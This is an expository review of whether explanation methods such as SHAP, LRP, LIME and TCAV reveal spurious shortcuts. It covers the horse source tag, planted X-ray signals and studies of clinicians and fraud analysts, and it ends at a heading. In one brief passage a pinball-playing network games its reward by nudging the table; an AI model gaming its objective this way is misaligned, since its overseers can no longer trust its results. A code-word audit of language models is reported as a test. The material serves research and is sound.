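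## Do explanations reveal a spurious feature that nobody is looking for?

Explanations have exposed shortcuts that nobody suspected. In the best-known case, attribution maps revealed that an image classifier recognised horses by a source tag, a mark in the corner of the photograph showing where it came from. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading his questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

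### The horse tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise small patches of an image. Both were trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both were very accurate on held-out photographs.

They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the model's output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, until every pixel has a share. The pixels' shares add up to the score:

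R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = *f*(x).

For pictures of horses, the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's maps mostly highlighted the lower left corner. The researchers then examined the photographs more closely and found that about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Nobody had noticed the tags because people rarely look through a whole dataset.

The maps only suggested that the model was using the tag, so the researchers edited pictures to check. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older model's predictions but left the network's almost unchanged. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

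Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes a map for every image in a class and groups similar maps together. For the older model's horse pictures, it found four groups. The maps in one group highlighted horses and riders, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The maps in the remaining two highlighted the tag, one group for upright photographs and one for wide ones.

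SpRAy also uncovered a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the edges of other photographs. For pictures of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without spotting this.

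An expected factor that is missing from a map can also be a clue, and a reviewer can notice it without knowing what the network is doing instead. Another of their networks played a pinball video game very well, but its maps stopped highlighting the flippers as training went on. The researchers watched its games and saw that it never used the flippers. It scored by nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over the same switch.

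Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) have since released tools for computing and clustering such maps, described in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*. They argue that explanations of individual cases don't show how a model behaves systematically, and that checking a large dataset by hand takes too long.

The horse tag was a favourable case, however, because it was visible, had nothing to do with horses, and appeared in the researchers' own photographs. It was also common enough that someone who looked at maps for ten random horse pictures would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one with a tag. SpRAy groups the maps automatically, but a person still has to look at each group and decide whether it shows a bad reason.

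### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would help a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for. They imagine an engineer whose employer gives her a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. In many of the earlier successes, including the classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies and the group's own debugging study from 2020, the researchers already knew about or suspected the spurious signal.

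They used three datasets: hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten breeds of dog. In each, they added a signal to the training images of one class: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

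Planting a signal doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, so they measured each model's reliance with a spurious score. For a signal that marks class *j*, the score is

P( prediction with the signal added = *j* | prediction without it ≠ *j* ).

A score of 0.9 for the tag means that when a tag is added to X-rays the model had placed in other classes, the model labels 90% of them as pre-puberty. The researchers called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. This gave them models whose true reasons they knew and could compare with the explanations.

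### What the maps showed

They tested four attribution methods that use gradients. Three were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The fourth was Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it works backwards through the network. To compare maps, they used a standard measure of how similar two images look. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They made four comparisons:

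- Known signal: the spurious model's map for a tagged image against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value means that the method finds a signal the reviewer already suspects.
- Cause for concern: the spurious model's map for an untagged image against the normal model's map for the same image. Despite the name, a high value means that nothing in the map would warn the reviewer.
- False alarm: the normal model's map for a tagged image against the spurious model's map for the same image. A high value means that a sound model looks like a bad one.
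- False alarm against the ideal: the normal model's map for a tagged image against the map that highlights only the tag.

These are the results for the tag in the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
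| False alarm against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the spurious model was given a tagged image, but they also partly highlighted it for the normal model, which didn't use it. With the plain gradient, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 for the spurious model and 0.56 for the normal one. In the dog photographs, it was 0.71 for the spurious model and 0.76 for the normal one, so the normal model looked slightly worse. A reviewer who rejected every model with a highlighted tag would reject some good ones.

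Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem on untagged images. Their results support this well for Guided Backpropagation, where the two models' maps were very similar. For the other three methods, the similarity was below 0.4, which is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. But two normal models might also produce different maps, and the paper's tables don't include that comparison. Even if her model's maps are unusual, the engineer has no normal model to compare them with.

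The blurred background was harder to detect even when the researchers looked for it. In the hand X-rays, similarity to the ideal map ranged from 0.13 to 0.21. Another appendix table, whose labels the paper doesn't define, appears to give much higher values for the same comparison, from 0.49 to 0.92, so the result for blur is less secure than the result for the tag.

These methods don't include SHAP. The closest is Integrated Gradients, which also divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the input features. The researchers used an all-black image as the baseline, a common choice. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a black pixel always gets zero credit. A black mark on an X-ray could therefore decide the prediction while its own pixels got no credit.

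### Testing concepts and training images

Two other kinds of explanation had a similar weakness. One, TCAV, measures how much a network's prediction of a class depends on a concept chosen by the user. The user collects images that show the concept, and a simple classifier learns to separate them from other images using the network's internal activity. This gives a direction in that activity that represents the concept, and TCAV measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for the class.

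For the hand X-rays, the concepts were parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the finger joints and the wrist. When the researchers added the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected the model's reliance on it, but it struggled with the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand, they found no significant difference between the spurious model and the normal one. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the maps, but it can only test concepts that somebody thinks to include.

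The other kind ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. If the most influential images for a tagged X-ray all have tags too, the reviewer might realise that the tag matters, but she first has to choose a tagged X-ray. A common measure of such rankings is how many of the top images belong to the same class as the test image. The spurious models scored higher than the normal one, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that this measure could give people false confidence in a bad model.

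### Two hundred reviewers

They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw the output of a dog-breed classifier, with one of the three kinds of explanation or none, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the others unaware. These are the median ratings:

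| Explanation | Unaware, normal model | Unaware, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led participants who were unaware of the spurious feature to reject the spurious model, and that only TCAV did so for participants who were told about it. But two of the explanations made some difference to unaware participants. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, which is not a rejection but is one point below their rating of the normal model. Those who saw no explanation gave both models a 4.

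Influential training images also lowered the rating of the normal model, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. One-point differences may not mean much here, because people who had been told about spurious signals but saw no explanation rated the spurious model higher than the normal one.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the 2022 measures are hard to interpret. For a model that relied on a stripe, they made ideal heatmaps, which highlighted exactly what they should, and heatmaps of pure noise. Both measures gave the two kinds nearly the same score. On the known-signal measure, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the cause-for-concern measure, they scored 0.991 and 0.996.

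Their alternative replaces the human reviewer with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's test accuracy, where guessing would give 0.5. The ideal heatmaps scored 0.823 and the noise scored 0.512.

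They then tested real explanations on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The planted signal was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. Heatmaps from Integrated Gradients scored 0.717 to 0.831 on one collection and 0.987 to 1.00 on the other. In the second collection, the classifier was almost always right even for images that had no planted signal and came from classes unrelated to it. People could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

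Explanations can contain information that people miss about a shortcut, but an engineer would have trouble using it. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each signal, using dozens of models that they knew relied on it. Anyone who can build those models already knows the signal, and could add it to some images and see whether the predictions change. A classifier trained on squares that could also detect stripes would be much more useful.

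It is also unclear what the classifier was detecting. For unrelated images without the signal, the ideal heatmaps contained no clue by design, and the classifier scored 0.492 on them. If real heatmaps for such images reveal that a model is spurious, they must contain something besides an accurate record of what the model used. Perhaps training on altered images leaves traces throughout the network.

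### Alarming sentences in clinical notes

Delaunay (2026) tested SHAP in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, an audit of language models that read a text and return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers, without writing any reasons. One task was to decide how urgently an emergency patient needs care.

Delaunay generated 300 short patient descriptions from templates. Each contained neutral details and one or two sentences with real warning signs, such as very low blood pressure. A third of the descriptions also contained an alarming sentence with no diagnostic value, for example that the patient's family was extremely worried. KernelSHAP treated each word as a feature and deleted words to measure how the prediction changed.

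To score an explanation, Delaunay took as many of its top-ranked words as there were words in the warning signs, and checked where they came from. These are the results for the smallest model:

| Source of the top-ranked words | KernelSHAP, three urgency levels | Random ranking | KernelSHAP, yes-or-no question | Random ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning signs | 48.3% | 32.5% | 48.7% | 33.5% |
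| Alarming sentence | 14.4% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 24.9% |

Delaunay concludes that the attribution methods "reliably isolate clinical flags over alarming confounders". That is generous, since fewer than half of KernelSHAP's top words came from the warning signs. More importantly, the alarming sentences could have a low share of the top words either because the model ignored them or because SHAP failed to show their influence.

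The first seems more likely. The alarming sentences were equally common at every level of urgency, so nothing in the set-up encouraged a model to rely on them. Deleting their words one at a time also barely changed the probability on average. But if the model did not use these sentences, the low share is weak evidence about whether SHAP would reveal a confounder that the model did use. A direct test, like the spurious score, would be to add an alarming sentence to a description and see whether the answer changes.

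The shares include only patients whom the model classified correctly. This keeps the model's errors from confusing the comparison, but it may exclude the patients who matter most. The smallest model was right about only 63.7% of patients on the three-level question, and its errors came from rating urgent patients as needing immediate care, a mistake that an alarming sentence could cause.

### Code words

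Another part of the audit gives better evidence about SHAP, because the models were certain to have relied on a code word. Delaunay instructed them to classify a routine note as needing immediate care if it contained a code word such as "velvet". The analysis covers only cases where the model obeyed. When there was a single code word, deleting it lowered the probability of "immediate" from about 0.98 to below 0.01.

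The table shows how often each method ranked the code words at the top. Leave-one-out, the simplest method, deletes one word at a time.

| Rule | Cases | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One code word | 22 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two words | 28 | 71.4% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Any of three words | 28 | 64.3% | 57.1% | 100% |
| Both of two words | 26 | 100% | 98.1% | 100% |
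| One code word and a decoy | 24 | 95.8% | 100% | 100% |

Shapley values do well here because they consider every combination of words. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two code words is present and 0 otherwise. If both are present, deleting one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each word 0. The Shapley value of each is

½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½.

The impossibility theorem for SHAP does not apply here, because a word is either present or absent.

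This shows that SHAP can find a decisive word even when another word makes it redundant. SHAP would probably help a reviewer who wasn't looking for the word, since "velvet" is an odd reason to treat a patient urgently. A word like "portable" would be easier to overlook, because it belongs in a medical record.

### A shortcut that is not a word

Some shortcuts don't correspond to any one feature. Delaunay also tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. In one dataset, e-SNLI, people had highlighted the words that justify the answer. For the smallest model, people had highlighted 56.5% of KernelSHAP's top words, compared with 21.6% for a random ranking. The model was right 86.3% of the time.

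On another dataset, HANS, the same model's accuracy fell to 66.3%, although its average confidence was 87.6%. Half of the pairs in HANS are designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. For example, "The nurse beside the doctor sneezed" contains the words "the doctor sneezed" in order, but it doesn't mean that the doctor sneezed. The model's errors were concentrated in pairs of this kind.

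A reviewer who saw only the e-SNLI explanations would have had little reason to suspect this. A model that uses the meaning of the sentences and one that merely matches words could both give high weight to "doctor" and "sneezed". A list of word weights doesn't show how the models use those words, which is where they differ.

### When the feature is absent from the reviewer's cases

In Delaunay's code-word test, every note contained the code word, "velvet". If a reviewer saw only notes without it, KernelSHAP could not give the word any weight, because it scores only the words in the note. The reviewer would have the same problem as the engineer who sees only untagged X-rays.

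A table of patient records is different because every feature has a column, even when its value is zero, so the reviewer can at least read the column names. An explanation still might not draw her attention to the right column. In the earlier experiment that joined flower measurements to tumour measurements, LIME had access to the flower columns, but its explanation missed them.

SHAP can also rank a rare shortcut very low. Suppose a model adds 70 percentage points to a patient's risk if the record contains a certain ward code, and 1% of patients have that code. With the whole patient population as the baseline, interventional SHAP gives the code

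- 0.7 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.693 for a patient who has it
- 0.7 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.007 for a patient who does not.

The average absolute value is about 0.014. A feature that shifts everyone's risk up or down by two percentage points would average 0.02 and rank higher. In a model with many features, the ward code might not appear in the top twenty, even though it determines the prediction for the patients who have it.

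Ranking features by their largest absolute value for any patient would move the ward code towards the top, but only if the sample includes a patient with that code. A random sample of 100 records would contain no such patient about 37% of the time.

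## How do people judge a model when its explanation agrees with them?

An explanation that shows an obviously bad reason can make people trust a model less. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a deliberately bad classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. They trained it on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

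The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were on photographs of a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again.

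| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that explanations can help people reject a bad model, but the conditions were favourable. Snow is easy to see and obviously irrelevant to whether an animal is a dog or a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited these students because the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations. Both mistakes also suggested that the classifier was relying on snow, and 17 of the students distrusted it before they saw any explanation.

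No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. At least one student must have named the snow and still trusted the classifier, since 25 of the 27 named the snow and 3 trusted the classifier. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations help people tell good models from bad ones.

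### Dogs on matching backgrounds

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) included both kinds of model. The researchers first checked that attributions can reveal a spurious background. They trained a network on pictures in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of pictures correctly when they showed only the background. The researchers then compared attributions for the full pictures with an ideal map based on the background alone. All 15 methods passed, with similarity scores from 0.78 (KernelSHAP) to 0.98, where 1 means identical.

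They then asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. More than 80% had some experience of machine learning. The classifiers identified ten breeds of dog. In the training pictures for the spurious model, each breed had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and sand dunes for the Newfoundland. Participants saw pictures, predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell. These are the average ratings:

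| Explanation | Normal model | Spurious model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People clearly preferred the normal model with the first two methods, but rated the spurious model slightly higher with Integrated Gradients. Most participants said the spurious model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended selling the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that an attribution method can reveal a spurious correlation without leading to reliable decisions.

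Participants were more decisive about models with other faults. They firmly rejected one trained on scrambled labels and one whose last layer had lost its training, but they did so because the predicted breeds were wrong. The researchers suggest that people may have relied on the predictions because they know about dogs. A doctor looking at a patient's predicted risk of dying within a year can't check the prediction this way.

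The paper's overall conclusion, that people fail to identify defective models from attributions, seems too strong for the gradient and SmoothGrad. But the experiment had no group without explanations, so the maps may not have caused the lower ratings. The test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, and someone who saw every Newfoundland on a sand dune might have become suspicious even without a map. In the group's 2022 study, though, people who had neither a warning nor explanations gave both models the same median rating.

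### Checking alerts with SHAP

Most people who use a model have to judge its individual predictions. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) studied how people check a model's alerts, as a bank employee does when deciding whether a flagged payment is fraudulent. In the first of two experiments, the model used five facts from census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 102 undergraduates on an introductory machine-learning course.

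Each student judged whether ten positive predictions were correct. They first saw the person's details and the model's confidence score, then saw the case again with SHAP values and could change their answer. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. The researchers treated the two conditions as equivalent if they differed by less than five percentage points, and a further test showed that any real difference was probably smaller than that.

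Afterwards, the students discussed the cases in small groups and wrote 22 reports on how they had decided. They took intuitive explanations as evidence that the prediction was correct, and typically adjusted the model's confidence score in their heads when an explanation was counter-intuitive. One group noticed that a positive capital gain had lowered a person's predicted chance of a high income. This made no sense to them, so they thought the true chance was higher. The doctor in the flu example would use an explanation in the same way. This did not make the students noticeably better at the task, although it seems reasonable.

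The second experiment measured agreement directly. The model used 13 features to predict whether pupils would pass mathematics. Before the main experiment, 20 students said how much each feature value should raise or lower a pupil's chances, and Weerts and colleagues compared these answers with the SHAP values. They then gave 57 people, mainly graduate students who knew the basics of SHAP, a set of cases with explanations and another set without.

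If agreement makes SHAP useful, people should gain more from explanations that match human intuition. The experiment showed no sign of this but was too small to rule it out. Even the estimate of SHAP's own effect was very uncertain, ranging from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by about 2.6.

People also tended to do worse on the cases where SHAP matched intuition, whether or not they saw the SHAP values. This result did not meet the strict threshold the researchers had set to allow for multiple tests, so it may be chance. But a real effect would not be very surprising. If a pupil with few absences and no previous failures fails the exam anyway, a person and a model that both rely on those two facts will make the same wrong prediction.

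The explanations changed the reasons people gave. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 people who didn't see SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw that it had a large SHAP value. For another pupil, plans for higher education came up in 1 of 17 answers without SHAP and 8 of 27 with it. So SHAP could draw people's attention to a feature they would otherwise have ignored, but it did not clearly improve their judgements.

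### Professional fraud analysts

Students judging census records have little experience and nothing at stake. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues worked with three professional analysts who review real online purchases for fraud (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*). The merchant's model gives each purchase a risk score. The software accepts low-risk purchases and declines high-risk ones, and the analysts review most of the rest. They can approve a purchase, decline it, or pass it to a senior colleague.

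The experiment had seven conditions with 500 purchases each. In one, the analysts saw only the details of the purchase. In another, they also saw the risk score. Three more each added an explanation from a different method: TreeSHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for decision trees. The last two added fake explanations, listing either random features or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.

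Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so the researchers also measured how much revenue the analysts' mistakes cost. They estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the merchant $300, including penalties and future fraud, while declining a genuine $100 purchase costs $80. They divided the total loss by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in.

| Information shown | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision |
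| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

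The risk score made the analysts almost 30 seconds faster. Adding TreeSHAP slowed them by 16 seconds, and none of the explanations significantly improved their decisions. The analysts caught a smaller share of the fraud with every explanation than with the score alone, but these differences were not statistically significant. Only about 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, or roughly 75 per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

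The real explanations made the analysts more confident, although their decisions were no better. The share of decisions they marked "I'm sure" was more than ten percentage points higher than with the score alone. The fake explanations did not have this effect, so the analysts were responding to what the explanations contained and could tell sensible factors from silly ones.

The fixed order of the conditions weakens this comparison. The analysts always saw the purchase details first, then the score, then the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the fake ones. By the end they may have learned to ignore explanations that didn't help, which could account for some of the difference in speed. Growing familiarity with the task could also have raised their confidence, but it doesn't explain why confidence fell when the fake explanations appeared.

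An earlier study by Jesus and colleagues in 2021, with the same three analysts and merchant, reached the more favourable conclusion that explanations improved accuracy. But half of the purchases in that study were fraudulent, it ignored their value, and the analysts could not pass difficult cases to a colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that such simplifications can make explanations look more useful than they are in practice.

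In a 2018 study, five anaesthetists used a system with SHAP explanations to predict dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. The system helped them, but critics point out that the study compared it only with having no system, so the predictions alone might have helped just as much.

### Clinicians and a biased model

To test whether explanations protect people from a bad model, researchers have to vary both the model's quality and whether people see explanations. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary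 disease.

They diagnosed two patients without help and six with predictions from an AI model. For three of the six, the model was a standard one. For the other three, it was systematically biased. One biased model, for example, was inclined to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of highlighted regions on the X-ray. Without help, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the models changed this, in percentage points:

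| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations may have reduced the harm from the biased models by about two points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from almost three points worse to about seven points better. Even at the favourable end of that range, clinicians would have done better with no model than with a biased model with explanations.

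This result is more troubling than a failure to notice a hidden flaw, because the highlighted regions were supposed to reveal that the models were biased. The husky experiment also showed students a bad reason, and most of them took it into account when judging the classifier. They may have done better than the clinicians because they knew about spurious correlations and because snow is easier to recognise as a bad reason than a patch of an X-ray. The students were also asked to judge the classifier, while the clinicians had to diagnose a patient and may have spent little time thinking about the model.

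*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a study in which radiologists who saw heatmaps explaining a model's predictions made more accurate diagnoses than radiologists who used a model without explanations. But those with heatmaps also overruled the model less often when it was wrong. Explanations can therefore improve average performance while making people less likely to catch the model's errors.

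### When clinicians approve of an explanation

Many medical researchers do not test whether explanations improve decisions. They either ask clinicians for their opinions of the explanations or do not evaluate the explanations at all. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations in any way and only 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals.

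Their own study is an example of such feedback. They interviewed 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany, including 12 cardiologists, about a prototype that uses seven blood measurements to warn of worsening heart failure. Everyone saw the same patient's prediction with three kinds of explanation: SHAP, a list of small changes to the measurements that would have altered the prediction, and a rule that was enough to produce it. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first.

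Ten participants said the SHAP explanation agreed with their reasoning. One cardiologist would have expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to be the most important factor, and said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Eleven commented positively on SHAP's effect on trust. Nine thought it gave them useful information about the accuracy or reliability of the prediction.

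That last response is worrying because SHAP values add up in the same way whether the prediction is right or wrong. A clinician can combine them with her own knowledge to form an opinion about accuracy, but the chart doesn't show how often the model has been right. Seven of the 15 also misunderstood or were confused by some part of the SHAP explanation, such as what a SHAP value was.

The study's design also made agreement likely. Before the interviews, two experienced cardiologists checked that the patient's case and the explanations were clinically plausible. This made sense for a study of how clinicians like to receive information, but it meant nobody interviewed had to react to an implausible explanation.

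The agreement may also have come from the training data. The researchers identified patients with worsening heart failure from entries in medical records, and confirmed each case by checking whether the patient had received furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid. If doctors had used NT-proBNP to diagnose and treat these patients, a model trained to reproduce their decisions would learn to use it too. Other doctors would then recognise their own reasoning in the model, including any mistakes that doctors commonly make.

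The clinicians' comments about trust were positive, but Haas and colleagues trained the model on 173 observations from 118 patients and call it inadequate for clinical use. They do not claim that the clinicians' approval of the explanation shows that the model is sound.

*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects abnormal heartbeats from 40 measurements of an electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical trace of the heart. The system computes SHAP values for each prediction and passes the largest ones to a language model, which writes a short report for the clinician. The researchers showed examples to 12 practising cardiologists, and 11 (91.7%) said the explanations increased their trust in the system.

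Across all the test data, the features with the highest average SHAP values were the duration of the heart's main electrical spike, the time to the next beat, and the height of the T-wave, which follows the spike. Khalid and colleagues say that a cardiologist would look at these first, and that this "confirms that our model has not learned spurious correlations". The ranking doesn't confirm this, because the researchers had selected the 40 measurements largely for being medically meaningful, so almost any ranking would have had something familiar at the top. The data also had no column for the hospital or the recording device, so if a device affected the measured height of the T-wave, its influence would appear in the ranking as "T-wave amplitude".

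The same paper contains better evidence about the model. The researchers trained it on one collection of ECGs and tested it on two others without retraining, and did the same with a neural network they describe as a black box. The table gives the F1 score for abnormal beats, which combines the share of abnormal beats a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

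| Model | Original collection | PTB-XL | Chapman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model with SHAP reports | 0.928 | 0.885 | 0.861 |
| Neural network | 0.932 | 0.891 | 0.855 |

These scores are an equally good reason to think that the first model and the neural network learned something that carries over to new patients, though only the first model came with a list of familiar factors. A cardiologist who chose between them by their explanations would prefer the first model, even though the two performed almost identically. She might still have good reasons to choose it, since it is much smaller and faster.

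Surveys like these can show whether clinicians understand an explanation, like its format and would be willing to use it, which matters because a tool can't help if clinicians refuse to use it. But trust is warranted only if it would fall when the model got worse, and a survey about one model can't test that. The 11 cardiologists might have reported the same increase in trust if the model had been wrong twice as often.

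### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. Explanations of a model's predictions are often ambiguous. A heatmap over a lung might mean that the model has recognised the shape of a tumour, or that it has responded to the brightness of that part of the image. A radiologist who hopes for the first will easily interpret the heatmap that way. The corporate team that Passi and Jackson observed interpreted both familiar and unfamiliar features favourably.

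A reviewer can reasonably treat an explanation that agrees with her as evidence that the model is sound, but she may overestimate how strong that evidence is. Its strength depends on how often a flawed model would also produce an agreeable explanation. Suppose that 90% of sound models and 60% of flawed ones would rank the factors she expects at the top. If she starts out 50% confident that the model is sound, seeing those factors at the top should raise her confidence to 60%. If she wrongly assumes that only 10% of flawed models would rank them there, she will be 90% confident. If she could interpret any explanation as agreeing with her, the agreement should not change her confidence at all.

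None of these user studies isolates confirmation bias. To do that, researchers would have to record what each participant expected before seeing the explanation, then check whether the participant examined explanations that matched the expectation as carefully as those that didn't. Weerts and colleagues came closest by measuring human intuition in advance, but they averaged it over a group. The fraud analysts' extra confidence is consistent with both confirmation bias and the simpler idea that people feel surer when they have more relevant information.

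### Stating the hypothesis first

Cinà and colleagues (2023) propose a remedy in *Fixing Confirmation Bias in Feature Attribution Methods via Semantic Match*. An explanation has a semantic match with a human concept if it behaves as the person's interpretation implies. To check this, the reviewer states a hypothesis about the model before looking at the explanations, in a form that a computer can test on each case. She then measures how well the explanations fit the hypothesis across a whole dataset. In experiments with tables and images, the researchers used this procedure to detect both desirable behaviour, such as attention to the relevant object, and reliance on spurious correlations.

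The group had argued earlier that the need for such a check depends on the data. "Blood pressure" has a clear meaning before anyone computes an attribution, but a person looking at a heatmap has to supply the meaning herself because a single pixel has no clear meaning.

Stating a hypothesis first would have made the ECG ranking more informative. Two of its top ten features measure the overall size or variability of the electrical signal. A cardiologist could regard these as useful signs of disease or worry that they depend on the recording equipment. If she decides after seeing the ranking, she can pick whichever view suits her opinion of the model. She would have to count these features against the model if she had written down beforehand that they should not be in the top ten.

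But a hypothesis is useful only if a flawed model would fail it. For the model that predicts pneumonia from the type of scanner and ignores the lungs, a reviewer might predict that an opacity will get a positive SHAP value in every patient who has one. With conditional SHAP and the original example data, the model passes, because the opacity gets 0.15 for each of these patients. If she instead predicts that the opacity will get more credit than the scanner, the model fails, while a model that uses only the opacity passes. But she would have to suspect the scanner already to choose the second hypothesis.

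## Can experts tell an acceptable factor from a spurious one?

Doctors' knowledge has sometimes helped to expose a dangerous pattern that an accuracy test would have missed. In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one system in the project, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This explanation was certain to be faithful because the rule was part of the model.

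### The asthma rule

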